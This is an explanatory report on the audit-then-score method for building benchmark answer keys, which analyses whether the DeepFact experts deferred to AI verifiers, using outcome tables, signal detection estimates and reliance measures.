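# Audit-then-score annotation: do human labellers defer to an AI verifier, and how can one tell?

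## What benchmark labels are and what it means to defer to an AI

Audit-then-score is a method for making the answer key of an AI benchmark. Human experts first answer every item. An AI system then disputes some of their answers and gives its reasons, and the experts decide which disputes to accept before anyone uses the key to score a model. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) named the method in *DeepFact* and applied it to claims in long, AI-written research reports. Their experts became far more accurate from round to round. This improvement alone does not show whether the experts were checking the AI's evidence or going along with its answers.

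### Answer keys and their errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a recorded answer called its label. Researchers give the items to a model and report the share of its answers that match the labels. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, each item is a sentence from a research report. Its label is "supported" if the scientific literature confirms the sentence, and "unsupported" if the literature contradicts it or does not settle the question.

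The usual way to get labels is to have a qualified person answer each item once and to treat that answer as correct from then on. The model's score is then

score = (items on which the model's answer equals the label) ÷ (all items).

The true answer appears nowhere in this formula. The expert's label stands in for it, which does no harm as long as the expert was right. Where the expert was wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, and a model that makes the expert's mistake gains it. On a key with one wrong label in ten, a perfect model gets 90%. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an AI arbitrator confirmed 191 errors in a human-labelled test set, and on those items three other models disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time. Each disagreement counted against the model. (The arbitrator was an AI too, so some of this may be a preference that models share.)

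Machine-learning researchers often call such labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that people always construct the labels, because somebody decides what to observe, which categories to allow and whose judgement counts. Expert interpretations can then pass to later users who lack the expertise to question them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe labels as frozen at release and copied into later benchmarks, mistakes included. For example, they found an item about business etiquette in Japan where the answer marked as preferred includes the claim that Japanese custom expects women to lead business meetings, while the rejected answer covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

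They found such items using the results of 114 models. Stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones when an item is correctly labelled, but this pattern tends to reverse when the label is wrong. Of the 200 items that best fitted the reversed pattern, 95% had wrong labels, though AI models rather than human experts judged which labels were wrong.

Label errors account for a larger share of a model's measured errors as models improve, because stronger models make fewer real mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 31% to 37% of the measured errors of the five most accurate models on a vision benchmark were on images that the study's judges called mislabelled. The real share may be higher, since the judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that an annotator found.

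Still, disagreement between good models and the answer key is only a reason to check the label. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. A verifier then checked the flagged questions and found the label wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. Replacing the flagged labels with the models' answers would therefore have introduced more errors than it corrected.

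### Why AI systems now check answer keys

Checking an answer key by hand is slow, and few people can do it. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim from a research report can take hours to verify and that a report can contain hundreds of claims. Even a slight change of topic can take experts outside their expertise, so having several experts check each claim is unrealistic. Huang's team could not rely on a single expert either, because PhD-level specialists working unaided got only 60.8% right on claims whose answers the team already knew.

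*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent that inspects a task's instructions, software environment and grading rules and lists any defects it finds, with evidence. The agent checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

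This figure covers ambiguous instructions, missing software and tests that reject valid solutions as well as wrong reference answers, so it is not a rate of wrong labels. Some of the findings are also mistaken. Reviewers who examined 56 major findings by hand fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. The agent also misses defects. It fully recovered 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed without its help.

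In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar tool on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The tool found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script checked for the drugs' names, so an answer that followed the instructions failed. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know the solution to a task stop noticing what they have left unstated. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks cost them less than $15. They intend experts to rule on the tool's findings, and audit-then-score likewise leaves the final decision to a human auditor. The value of that decision depends on how the auditor reaches it.

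### Independent and dependent verification

Statistical offices faced this problem long ago in census work, where clerks converted written answers, such as a person's occupation, into numeric codes and other clerks checked them. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, defines two ways of checking. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first clerk's code and decides whether it is correct. In independent verification, one or more other clerks code the same record without seeing the first code, and the final code is chosen by a rule such as majority vote.

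Dependent verification is cheaper and quicker, but it misses many errors. The rule of thumb at Statistics Sweden was that checkers left half of the wrong codes unchanged. In one sample from the 1965 Swedish census, they removed 53% of the errors in an easy variable, a person's relationship to the head of the household, but only 34% of the errors in industry, which took a three-digit code. Lyberg cautions that the study's method probably exaggerated the failures. But Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, which describes practice at the US National Center for Health Statistics, reports that dependent checkers agreed with a wrong code up to 70% of the time in some cases. They almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one, so their mistakes favoured the existing code.

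Audit-then-score is a form of dependent verification. The AI verifier bases its verdict on the claim and the surrounding report, but the expert who rules on the dispute sees the current label alongside the AI's verdict, each with its rationale (the written reasons and evidence behind it).

The census figures do not apply directly to audit-then-score, though. A census checker saw one answer, and it was easiest to leave it unchanged. An expert in audit-then-score sees two, and in the first round of auditing one of them is the expert's own, so the expert could be drawn toward either. The AI also gives reasons for its verdict, while the census checker saw only a code number. Those reasons give the expert more to check, but also more that could persuade them.

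### Deference and reasonable reliance

Labellers defer to an AI when they give a label because the AI gave it, rather than because they checked the evidence. Deference depends on the reason for the label, not on whether the label is correct. An expert who opens the cited study, finds that it supports the verifier's label and switches to that label is not deferring. Switching because the verifier is usually right is deference, even if the new label is better.

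Deferring to an AI can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the argument that if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing your own weaker reasons into its answer risks lowering your accuracy, so you should let its answer replace your reasons. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Lange rejects it for AI, partly because an opaque system with a good record comes to look infallible, and prefers to count the AI's output as one reason among others. On this view, users should hold back from deferring when a question lies outside the system's validated domain, when the system has a record of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange calls both positions deference, but annotation needs a narrower sense, in which an expert who weighs the AI's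 verdict as one reason and still checks the evidence is not deferring.

Deferring to an AI can be reasonable. A doctor who follows a well-tested diagnostic system without checking its output may be serving the patient well. The same deference from an annotator harms a benchmark, because the benchmark exists to test AI systems and needs labels that could show those systems to be wrong. For a single item, a label copied from an accurate verifier is better than an expert's wrong one. But if experts copy every verdict, the verifier will match the labels perfectly whatever its real accuracy, and nobody can use the labels to find its errors.

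Experts may also check more or less thoroughly. They may open every source, open only one, or just read the rationale. An expert who reads only the rationale can judge whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the cited study contains what the rationale attributes to it.

People can defer to an AI without meaning to. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on an initial suggestion, whoever made it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, apply older work on dependent verification to AI suggestions: people save effort by accepting a suggestion, and they assume that a system's suggestions follow some logic even when they are wrong. In audit-then-score, the two biases may push experts in opposite directions, because experts see their own first label before the AI's verdict.

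### Four outcomes for one claim

Suppose a research report says, "A 2019 field trial found that drip irrigation cut water use by 40% on clay soils." The trial's summary gives 40% as the average saving across all soils, but a later table gives 12% for clay. The correct label for the sentence is "unsupported", and anyone who reads only the summary will get it wrong.

| Expert's first label | AI's verdict | Final label | Outcome |
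|---|---|---|---|
| supported (wrong) | unsupported (right) | unsupported (right) | Correct adoption |
| unsupported (right) | supported (wrong) | supported (wrong) | Wrong adoption |
| supported (wrong) | unsupported (right) | supported (wrong) | Refused correction |
| supported (wrong) | supported (wrong) | supported (wrong) | Shared error |

An expert who correctly adopts the AI's correction may have checked the table and seen the 12%, or may have assumed that the AI knew better. The final label is the same either way, so if the verifier is usually right, an expert who always defers will produce mostly correct adoptions, much as a careful checker would. Wrong adoptions are stronger evidence of deference, because the expert could have read the table, although a careless check can produce them too. An expert who always defers never refuses a correction, so a few refusals are some evidence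 of independent judgement, though not necessarily of good judgement.

When the AI verifier's verdict and the existing label are wrong in the same way, they match, so no one audits the claim and the wrong label stays in the answer key.

### Why agreement between annotators cannot reveal deference

Benchmark makers commonly ask two or more people to label the same items and report how often they agree. When the people worked separately, agreement is good evidence that a label is correct. In a study of cause-of-death coding that Harris describes, a code that three independent coders all chose was correct 98.5% of the time, while a code that only two chose was correct just under 80% of the time.

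Agreement among annotators is better evidence that a label is right when they judged it independently. Suppose three annotators each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no labels right and make their mistakes independently. All three agree on 37% of the items (0.7³ + 0.3³), and when they agree they are right about 93% of the time. If all three instead copy the same AI verifier's verdicts, they agree on every item and are right exactly as often as the verifier, whether that is 95% of the time or 55%. Three people who had checked every source thoroughly would also agree on nearly everything, so one can't tell from a high agreement rate whether annotators checked the sources or copied the AI.

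Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when they saw the same suggestions. This problem predates AI. Lyberg cites a case in which two coders both stop reading the instructions too early and outvote a third who read to the end. Huang and colleagues note that agreement does not reveal blind spots that annotators share. Rather than rely on agreement, they hid claims with known answers among the others so that they could count right and wrong labels.

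## How audit-then-score works, round by round

In round 0 of audit-then-score, experts label unaided. In each later round, an auditor reviews the cases where one AI verifier disagrees with the answer key. In the DeepFact study, human experts audited the disagreements of three verifiers in turn, each stronger than the one before.

### The algorithm

Huang and colleagues treat the benchmark as a list that changes from round to round. After t rounds it is

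B_t = {(cᵢ, dᵢ, yᵢ, ρᵢ)},

with one entry for each claim i. The claim c is a sentence from a research report, and d is the full report, which a reader may need in order to work out what the sentence refers to. The current label is y, and ρ is the rationale for it. A round has four steps:

1. The verifier reads every claim with its report and returns a verdict ŷ and a rationale ρ̂. The organisers save all the verdicts.
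2. Wherever ŷ differs from y, the verifier's verdict and rationale become a proposal to change the label.
3. For each proposal, the auditor compares ρ̂ with ρ and accepts the proposal if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The accepted verdicts and rationales replace the old ones, which gives B_{t+1}. Only then do the organisers score the verifier, by comparing its saved verdicts with the new labels.

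Step 2 depends only on the verdicts. If the verifier and the key give the same verdict, nobody reviews the claim in that round, even if their rationales contradict each other. A shared error therefore stays in the key until a later verifier disputes it.

Under the rule in step 3, the expert decides on the quality of the two rationales, without considering the verifier's track record. An expert who defers to the verifier therefore breaks the rule, but the algorithm records only the decision, not how the expert reached it.

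Step 4 ties the verifier's score to the auditor's decisions. Suppose the verifier disputes D of N labels and the auditor accepts A of the disputes. The verifier's score is (N − D)/N against the old labels and (N − D + A)/N against the new ones. With 100 claims, 30 disputes and 20 acceptances, the score rises from 70% to 90%. The verifier loses points only on disputes that the auditor rejects, so an auditor who accepts too readily inflates the verifier's score.

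The experts chose among three labels, "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", and the team merged the last two into "unsupported" for scoring. A sentence is unsupported if any part of it is faulty. In one of the paper's examples, a report correctly names the question sets that researchers used to test an agent called DeepResearcher, but describes them all as multi-hop, meaning that each answer requires combining several facts. One of them, Natural Questions, is generally not considered multi-hop, so the human label is "contradictory". The team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, confirmed the names but missed the multi-hop error.

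### One claim from the paper

In another example of an auditor's task, a report on evaluating long AI-written texts states that some researchers propose training dedicated reward models for the job, and cites a paper by Wu and colleagues. (A reward model is an AI model that predicts which outputs people would prefer.) Huang and colleagues print the sentence with the human and AI verdicts and a short rationale for each. They do not give the order of events, so the sequence here, in which the human label comes first, is invented.

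The benchmark entry holds the sentence, the report, the label "unsupported" and the human labeller's rationale. According to the rationale, Wu's paper attributes a reward model to Zhang and colleagues, but Zhang's team did not train one and used existing language models as judges. DeepFact-Eval checks the sentence and returns "supported", because Wu's paper describes Zhang's work as proposing a reward model for long texts. This verdict differs from the label, so it becomes a proposal.

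The two rationales agree on what Wu's paper contains but conflict over Zhang's, and the auditor can settle that only by opening Zhang's paper. The paper on DeepFact-Eval presents this case as one of the verifier's errors, so a careful auditor would reject the proposal. The entry would stay unchanged, and the verifier would lose a point.

An auditor who stopped at Wu's paper would find the passage the verifier relied on, and might well accept the verifier's rationale. The label would become "supported", the verifier would gain the point, and its rationale would replace the human one. In the next round, a challenger would then have to beat the mistaken rationale.

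### The experts and their reports

This procedure produced DeepFact-Bench, a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 reports. The team labelled the 323 claims in the validation set, which come from five computer science reports. Outside experts labelled the 621 claims in the test set, which come from the other 15 reports.

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The team preferred current students to professors because professors had often been less attentive to fine detail in pilot audits. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three AI research systems (OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Gemini Deep Research and the open-source OpenDeepResearch) each wrote two reports in response. The student then picked the report from each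 system that they felt most confident checking.

At three reports per student, 15 reports works out to five experts, apparently one for each field, so the results depend on the habits of very few people. If one of the five tended to go along with the AI, that would affect about a fifth of the labels.

The team sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as probably wrong. The checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same system was the verifier in the first round of auditing. The test set therefore over-represents claims that this system was inclined to call unsupported, which may be one reason the first round produced so many disputes.

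Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the team told the experts they had to pass hidden tests to receive the full amount. The tests give experts a reason to be careful, but they reward correct answers however the expert reaches them. Once the AI's verdicts are visible, an expert who suspects the AI is usually right can protect their pay by agreeing with it, although the team did not tell the experts how good each verifier was.

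### The known-answer items

The hidden tests were 143 known-answer items among the 621 claims. The team made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. It based the errors on mistakes that it had seen AI research systems make, and sorted them by the stage of research at which they occur:

- **Collecting evidence.** A report credits one study of antibiotic resistance in soil with a finding about mobile pieces of DNA, and another with a finding about how long resistance genes persist. The altered sentence swaps the two citations.
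- **Analysing it.** A report puts resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered sentence makes it one in every 300.
- **Generalising from it.** A report describes persistence as one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores, alongside motivation and age. The altered sentence makes persistence the primary factor and gives the other two little influence.

This method needs little expertise. The team only had to confirm that its own change had introduced an error, since one error makes the whole sentence unsupported even if the rest is true. Supported items are harder to make because every part of the sentence has to be right, so the team chose 23 narrow claims with explicit citations, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked each claim against its source.

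About a month after the labelling, the experts saw the known-answer items again, with an explanation of how the team had made them. They agreed with 142 of the 143 answers (99.3%). They also relabelled the ordinary claims and matched their own earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts could see every verifier's verdict and rationale while they worked, so an expert who had followed the AI the first time could follow it again.

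The mix of items also affects what the accuracy figures mean. Planted errors make up 84% of the known-answer items, while only 27% of the other test claims are unsupported. An expert who marked every known-answer item "unsupported" would therefore score 83.9%, well above the 60.8% that the experts scored on their own. The experts got 56 of these items wrong, and only 23 of the items were true sentences, so they missed at least 33 planted errors.

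Accuracy on these items mostly measures how often experts catch errors, and much less how often they reject true sentences. Experts could therefore improve their accuracy by becoming more suspicious in general, for instance after seeing the AI dispute many claims they had passed. Huang and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for true and altered sentences together, which cannot rule this out.

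### Accuracy in each round

The table gives the verifier, the workload and the result for each round. The counts of correct answers follow from the published percentages.

| Round | Verifier | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% (87 of 143) |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% (115) |
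| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.71% | 85.3% or 86.0% (122 or 123) |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.68% | 90.9% (130) |

The paper gives two figures for round 2, which differ by a single claim. One analysis gives 85.3%. Another gives 0.86, and a third implies 86.0%, since it puts round 3 ahead of round 2 by 4.9 points.

In SmolAgents, a main agent hands searches to a sub-agent, which browses websites for evidence. DeepFact-Eval follows a more fixed routine. It reads the whole report for context, writes up to five search queries, summarises the documents it finds, and then questions those documents about details the summaries left out. It can run this cycle twice before giving a verdict. The verifiers in rounds 1 and 2 used the same underlying model but searched differently. Round 3 kept the round 2 routine with a different model.

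To test whether a few unusual reports accounted for the gains, the team drew 20,000 random resamples of the 15 reports. The 4.9-point improvement from round 2 to round 3 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. This method treats the reports as independent, but each expert labelled three of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

In their original abstract, Huang and colleagues wrote that the rise took place across four rounds, counting the unaided one. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, they changed this to "three additional" rounds, which is clearer because an AI took part in only three. They also specified that model scores refer to a frozen release of the benchmark. Both accuracy figures are unchanged.

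Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account by members of the team, attributes the improvement to the change in task. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. This is plausible, and it fits the case of an expert who missed a swapped citation but recognises the mistake once someone points it out. But an auditor who no longer has to search for evidence can also finish the task without opening a source.

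Comparing rounds cannot separate these possibilities. The verifier got stronger each round, but the experts also returned to the same reports with more practice, and no group of experts reconsidered their labels without seeing AI output.

The experts gained 43 correct answers on the known-answer items between round 0 and round 3, and 28 of those came in round 1. They didn't have to write their own rationale for changing a label until round 2, so the largest improvement is the least documented. For changes in round 1, the AI's rationale may be the only explanation on file, and it shows what the expert read, not what the expert checked. Some disputes in round 2 may therefore have set one AI's rationale against another's, with no human argument on either side.

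### How long the experts spent

The three rounds of auditing took 34.5% of the experts' time. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that auditing takes little time compared with the initial labelling, which any expert benchmark needs. Fewer claims needed work in each successive round, as the verifiers' verdicts matched the key more often.

Experts also spent less time on each claim in later rounds. Dividing each round's share of the time by its number of claims gives a little over half as long per claim in round 1 as in round 0, and about 30% as long in rounds 2 and 3. The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours. If 400 hours had gone to the test set alone, experts would have spent about 25 minutes on a claim in round 0 and between seven and eight minutes in rounds 2 and 3. The true times may well be shorter, since some of the hours went to the validation set. In the team's pilot, a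 single difficult claim could take hours.

The team attributes the time savings partly to the experts' growing familiarity with the reports, claims and evidence. The AI's rationale can also save time by leading the expert to the right paper. But experts would also save time if they increasingly accepted proposals without opening the sources. Time per claim nearly halved between rounds 1 and 2, even though experts then had to begin writing rationales for their changes.

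Running the verifier costs much less than the experts' time. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs an estimated $1.16 per claim, or about $720 for the whole test set, while 400 hours of expert work at $30 an hour costs $12,000. Anyone trying to cut costs will look for ways to use experts less.

### Auditing fewer disputes

One way to save expert time is to audit only some of the disputes and leave the other labels alone. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect by replaying the study with a random share of the disputes audited in each round. Accuracy on the known-answer items came out as follows:

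| Disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

A wrong label that escapes review in one round can come up again in the next, and by round 3 the 50% and 75% schedules have made up some of their early lag behind full auditing. The 25% schedule has not caught up, trailing by 14.0 points after round 1 and 14.7 after round 3. After three rounds, auditing 75% of disputes gives accuracy within 1.4 points of auditing all of them, and auditing 50% gives the same accuracy as two rounds of full auditing. However, some of the disputes in the replay never took place. A label that experts corrected in round 1 would still have been wrong in round 2 under a schedule that skipped it, and open to a new challenge that no expert ever ruled on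 under those conditions.

The replay can help plan a budget, but it doesn't show how the experts reached their decisions. Accuracy would also have risen faster with more auditing if they had accepted every proposal from a verifier more accurate than themselves.

The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changes only if both the human expert and an AI auditor agree. With this rule, accuracy was 0.88 instead of 0.86 in round 2, and 0.902 instead of 0.909 in round 3. On 143 items, that is three more correct labels in round 2 and one fewer in round 3. The team interprets this as a trade-off in which the rule blocks some good changes as well as some bad ones, but the differences are too small to show whether the rule helps. A second AI is also a poor safeguard against experts who defer, since it may accept the same verifier mistakes that they do.

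### AI systems as auditors

Huang and colleagues then tested auditing without any human. Each of the three verifiers first labelled the known-answer items alone, then audited the other two, choosing between its own answer and theirs wherever they differed.

In every pairing, the audited labels were more accurate than those of the agent under audit. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, the audited labels were more accurate than those either version produced alone, whichever one was the auditor. This is good evidence that the auditor was telling better answers from worse ones. If it had always accepted the other agent's verdict, it would only have matched that agent's accuracy, and if it had always refused, it would have kept its own.

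Which agent was the auditor also made little difference. SmolAgents auditing the GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval did about as well as the reverse. The team concludes that an audit is limited more by the evidence the auditor is given than by the auditor's skill, so further progress must come from verifiers that find more evidence. That may hold for AI auditors, which in this test could only choose between two existing answers, but a human auditor can open a third paper, as the dispute over reward models requires. When both agents had made the same mistake, the AI auditor had no correct answer to choose. This may have happened fairly often, since all three agents ran on OpenAI models and two of them used the same one.

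### Keeping the key up to date

The team plans to hand most future audits to AI auditors and bring experts back for periodic checks, until accuracy on the known-answer items reaches 100%. A new verifier can trigger an audit only if it is more accurate on those items than the current benchmark. None of the competing fact-checkers outperformed DeepFact-Eval on them, so the team ran no audits for those fact-checkers and counted all their disagreements with the key as errors.

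Because the labels can change, a score means little unless readers know which version of the answer key produced it. Huang and colleagues ask the benchmark's maintainers to number each version and publish a log of accepted changes. Researchers who compare models over time should either use one frozen version or rescore the models' saved answers against the same version. Auditing stops when the budget runs out, accuracy on the known-answer items levels off, or a date fixed in advance arrives.

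The team recognises that repeated updates could gradually fit the answer key to the AI systems' reasoning style or search habits. Experts therefore re-audit the benchmark once AI-driven updates have changed more than about 5% of the labels, or roughly 47 of the 944. But experts who defer to the AI would approve the drift they are supposed to correct. The known-answer items could expose this deference, but the original experts have now seen the answers to the original 143, so a re-audit by the same people would need new items.

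## Counting how labels change after experts see the AI's verdict

For every known-answer item, the organisers can tell whether the expert's first label, the AI's verdict and the expert's label after the audit were each right, which gives eight possible patterns. Huang and colleagues report the share of items in each pattern, so readers can calculate how often the experts accepted correct challenges and how often they accepted incorrect ones.

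### The eight patterns

The percentages in this table come from the paper, and the counts are reconstructed from them. One item is 0.7% of the 143, so each rounded percentage matches only one whole-number count.

| Expert before | AI verdict | Expert after | Share | Items | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 44.8% | 64 | Both right |
| wrong | right | right | 22.4% | 32 | Correct adoption |
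| right | wrong | right | 13.3% | 19 | Correct label kept |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% | 16 | Shared error |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% | 8 | Refused correction |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2.8% | 4 | Wrong adoption |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0.0% | 0 | Expert corrects both |
| right | right | wrong | 0.0% | 0 | Expert spoils a label both had right |

The paper does not specify which round these figures describe, but the totals match only round 1. The experts were right on 87 items (64 + 19 + 4), or 60.8%, before they saw the AI's verdicts and on 115 (64 + 32 + 19), or 80.4%, afterwards. The AI was right on 104 (64 + 32 + 8), or 72.7%.

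The two empty patterns are expected, because nobody reviews an item on which the expert and the AI agree. All the changes therefore come from the 63 disputed items. The AI was right on 40 of these and the expert on 23.

The 16 shared errors limit what a single round can achieve. Even an auditor who settled all 63 disputes correctly would have ended with 127 right labels, or 88.8%. The key reached 130 right labels in round 3, so later verifiers must have exposed at least three of the shared errors.

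The AI was right on 74% of the items that the experts got right (64 of 87) and on 71% of those they got wrong (40 of 56), so its mistakes were almost unrelated to theirs. This is close to ideal for auditing, because an AI that struggled with the same items as the experts would have left more of their errors undisputed. Most of these items contain planted errors, though, and when an expert misses a naturally occurring mistake, an AI may be more likely to miss it too.

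### Good and bad challenges

The experts changed 36 of the 143 labels, or 25%. This figure says little by itself, because it would be the same if all 36 changes had been for the worse. The useful rates treat correct and incorrect challenges separately:

- The experts accepted 32 of 40 correct challenges, or 80% (95% interval 65% to 90%).
- They accepted 4 of 23 wrong challenges, or 17% (95% interval 7% to 37%).

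Huang and colleagues take the many correct adoptions and the many correct labels kept as a sign that the experts were actively evaluating the AI's evidence. The correct adoptions are weak evidence for this, because an expert who always deferred would also have made all 40. The 19 correct labels that experts kept against a wrong verdict are much stronger evidence.

The experts also did not accept challenges at random. Picking 36 of the 63 at random would have meant accepting about 23 correct challenges and 13 wrong ones on average. The chance of getting a split as lopsided as the actual 32 to 4 that way is well under one in 10,000.

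The 17% also gives a rough upper limit on one kind of deference. Suppose experts accepted a fixed share of challenges without checking them, whether or not the AI was right, and judged the rest on the evidence. They would have accepted at least that share of the wrong challenges, so the share can't be much more than 17%, or 37% at the top of the interval. At 17%, blind acceptance would account for about 7 of the 32 correct adoptions.

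This limit does not apply to experts who defer selectively. An expert might accept the AI's verdict when unsure of their own label and refuse it when confident, without opening a source in either case. If experts are more often right when they are confident, this habit leads them to adopt more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Huang's team asked experts in round 0 whether they were certain, confident or uncertain about each label, so it could test this by calculating acceptance rates for each confidence level, but the published figures don't include that breakdown.

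They also do not separate the individual experts. With five experts, each would have faced only four or five wrong challenges on known-answer items, so one expert who accepted everything could have produced all four wrong adoptions. The pooled rate of 17% is equally consistent with five experts who each slip occasionally. The intervals above also assume that the items are independent, and should be wider if experts differ much in how readily they accept challenges.

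### Judgement and willingness to accept

An expert can accept more correct challenges just by accepting more challenges overall. Signal detection theory separates an expert's willingness to accept challenges from the ability to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people who receive AI advice, and the same method works for audits.

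The theory assumes that each challenge leaves the expert with an impression of how convincing it is. Correct challenges are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. In the standard model, each kind forms a bell curve of the same width, and the expert accepts any challenge above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is the sensitivity, d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the bias, c:

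d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct challenges that the expert accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the experts in round 1, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.174) = −0.94, which gives

d′ = 0.84 + 0.94 ≈ 1.8

c = −½ (0.84 − 0.94) ≈ 0.05.

A sensitivity of zero would mean that the experts accepted wrong challenges as often as correct ones. A negative bias would mean that they leaned toward accepting challenges, and a positive bias that they leaned toward refusing them, so 0.05 is close to neutral. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 1.0 to 2.5 for sensitivity and about −0.3 to 0.4 for bias, so the experts could have leaned moderately either way.

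The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This would often happen with rates calculated separately for each expert. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses signal detection to test how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends adding one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of challenges. An expert who accepted none of five wrong challenges would then get a rate of 0.5/6, or 8%. Applying the correction to the pooled counts lowers sensitivity slightly, to 1.7.

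Berger's team reanalysed 10 datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, which is a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer. The DeepFact experts rejected wrong verdicts at a similar rate (83%) but accepted correct ones more than twice as often as the people in these datasets.

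The difference may come from the task as much as from the people. A dermatologist judging a photograph has nothing further to look up, while an expert auditing a claim can open the paper that the AI cites. Planted errors are also easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out.

Signal detection can also help explain the experts' errors. They settled 12 of the 63 disputes wrongly, refusing 8 valid corrections and adopting 4 wrong ones. Because the AI was right in most disputes, the best threshold would have leaned toward accepting its challenges, with a bias of about −0.3, but using that threshold would have reduced the errors by only about one. Nearly all the errors came from failing to tell good challenges from bad, rather than from trusting the AI too much or too little overall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for separating these two sources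 of loss, because the usual definition of appropriate reliance combines how often people follow an AI with how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad.

### What complete deference would have produced

An expert who accepted every challenge would have ended with exactly the AI's answers. An expert who ignored every challenge would have kept the unaided labels. Both are easy to compare with what happened:

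| Behaviour in the 63 disputes | Right labels out of 143 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every challenge | 87 | 60.8% |
| Accept 36 at random | about 97 | 68% |
| Accept every challenge | 104 | 72.7% |
| The experts in round 1 | 115 | 80.4% |
| Settle every dispute correctly | 127 | 88.8% |

Blind acceptance at any rate would give an average accuracy of at most 72.7%, so the observed 80.4% is evidence against complete deference in round 1. The gap is only 11 items. It arises because the experts refused 27 of the AI's challenges, rightly in 19 cases and wrongly in 8, and a split that uneven is on the edge of what chance could produce (p ≈ 0.05). But if the experts had deferred completely, they would not have refused any challenges.

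### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice have their own names for these rates. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that only count cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

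- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person ends up right. For the DeepFact experts it is 32/40, or 80%.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person ends up right. For the DeepFact experts it is 19/23, or 83%.

RSR is therefore 100% minus the rate at which experts accepted wrong challenges. Other studies summarise the same counts differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction, the switch fraction and accuracy with initial disagreement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defines an appropriate reliance ratio as the acceptance rate for correct advice divided by the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

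| Measure | Calculation for round 1 | Result | If experts had always deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 116/143 | 81% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 36/63 | 57% | 100% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 51/63 | 81% | 63% |
| RAIR | 32/40 | 80% | 100% |
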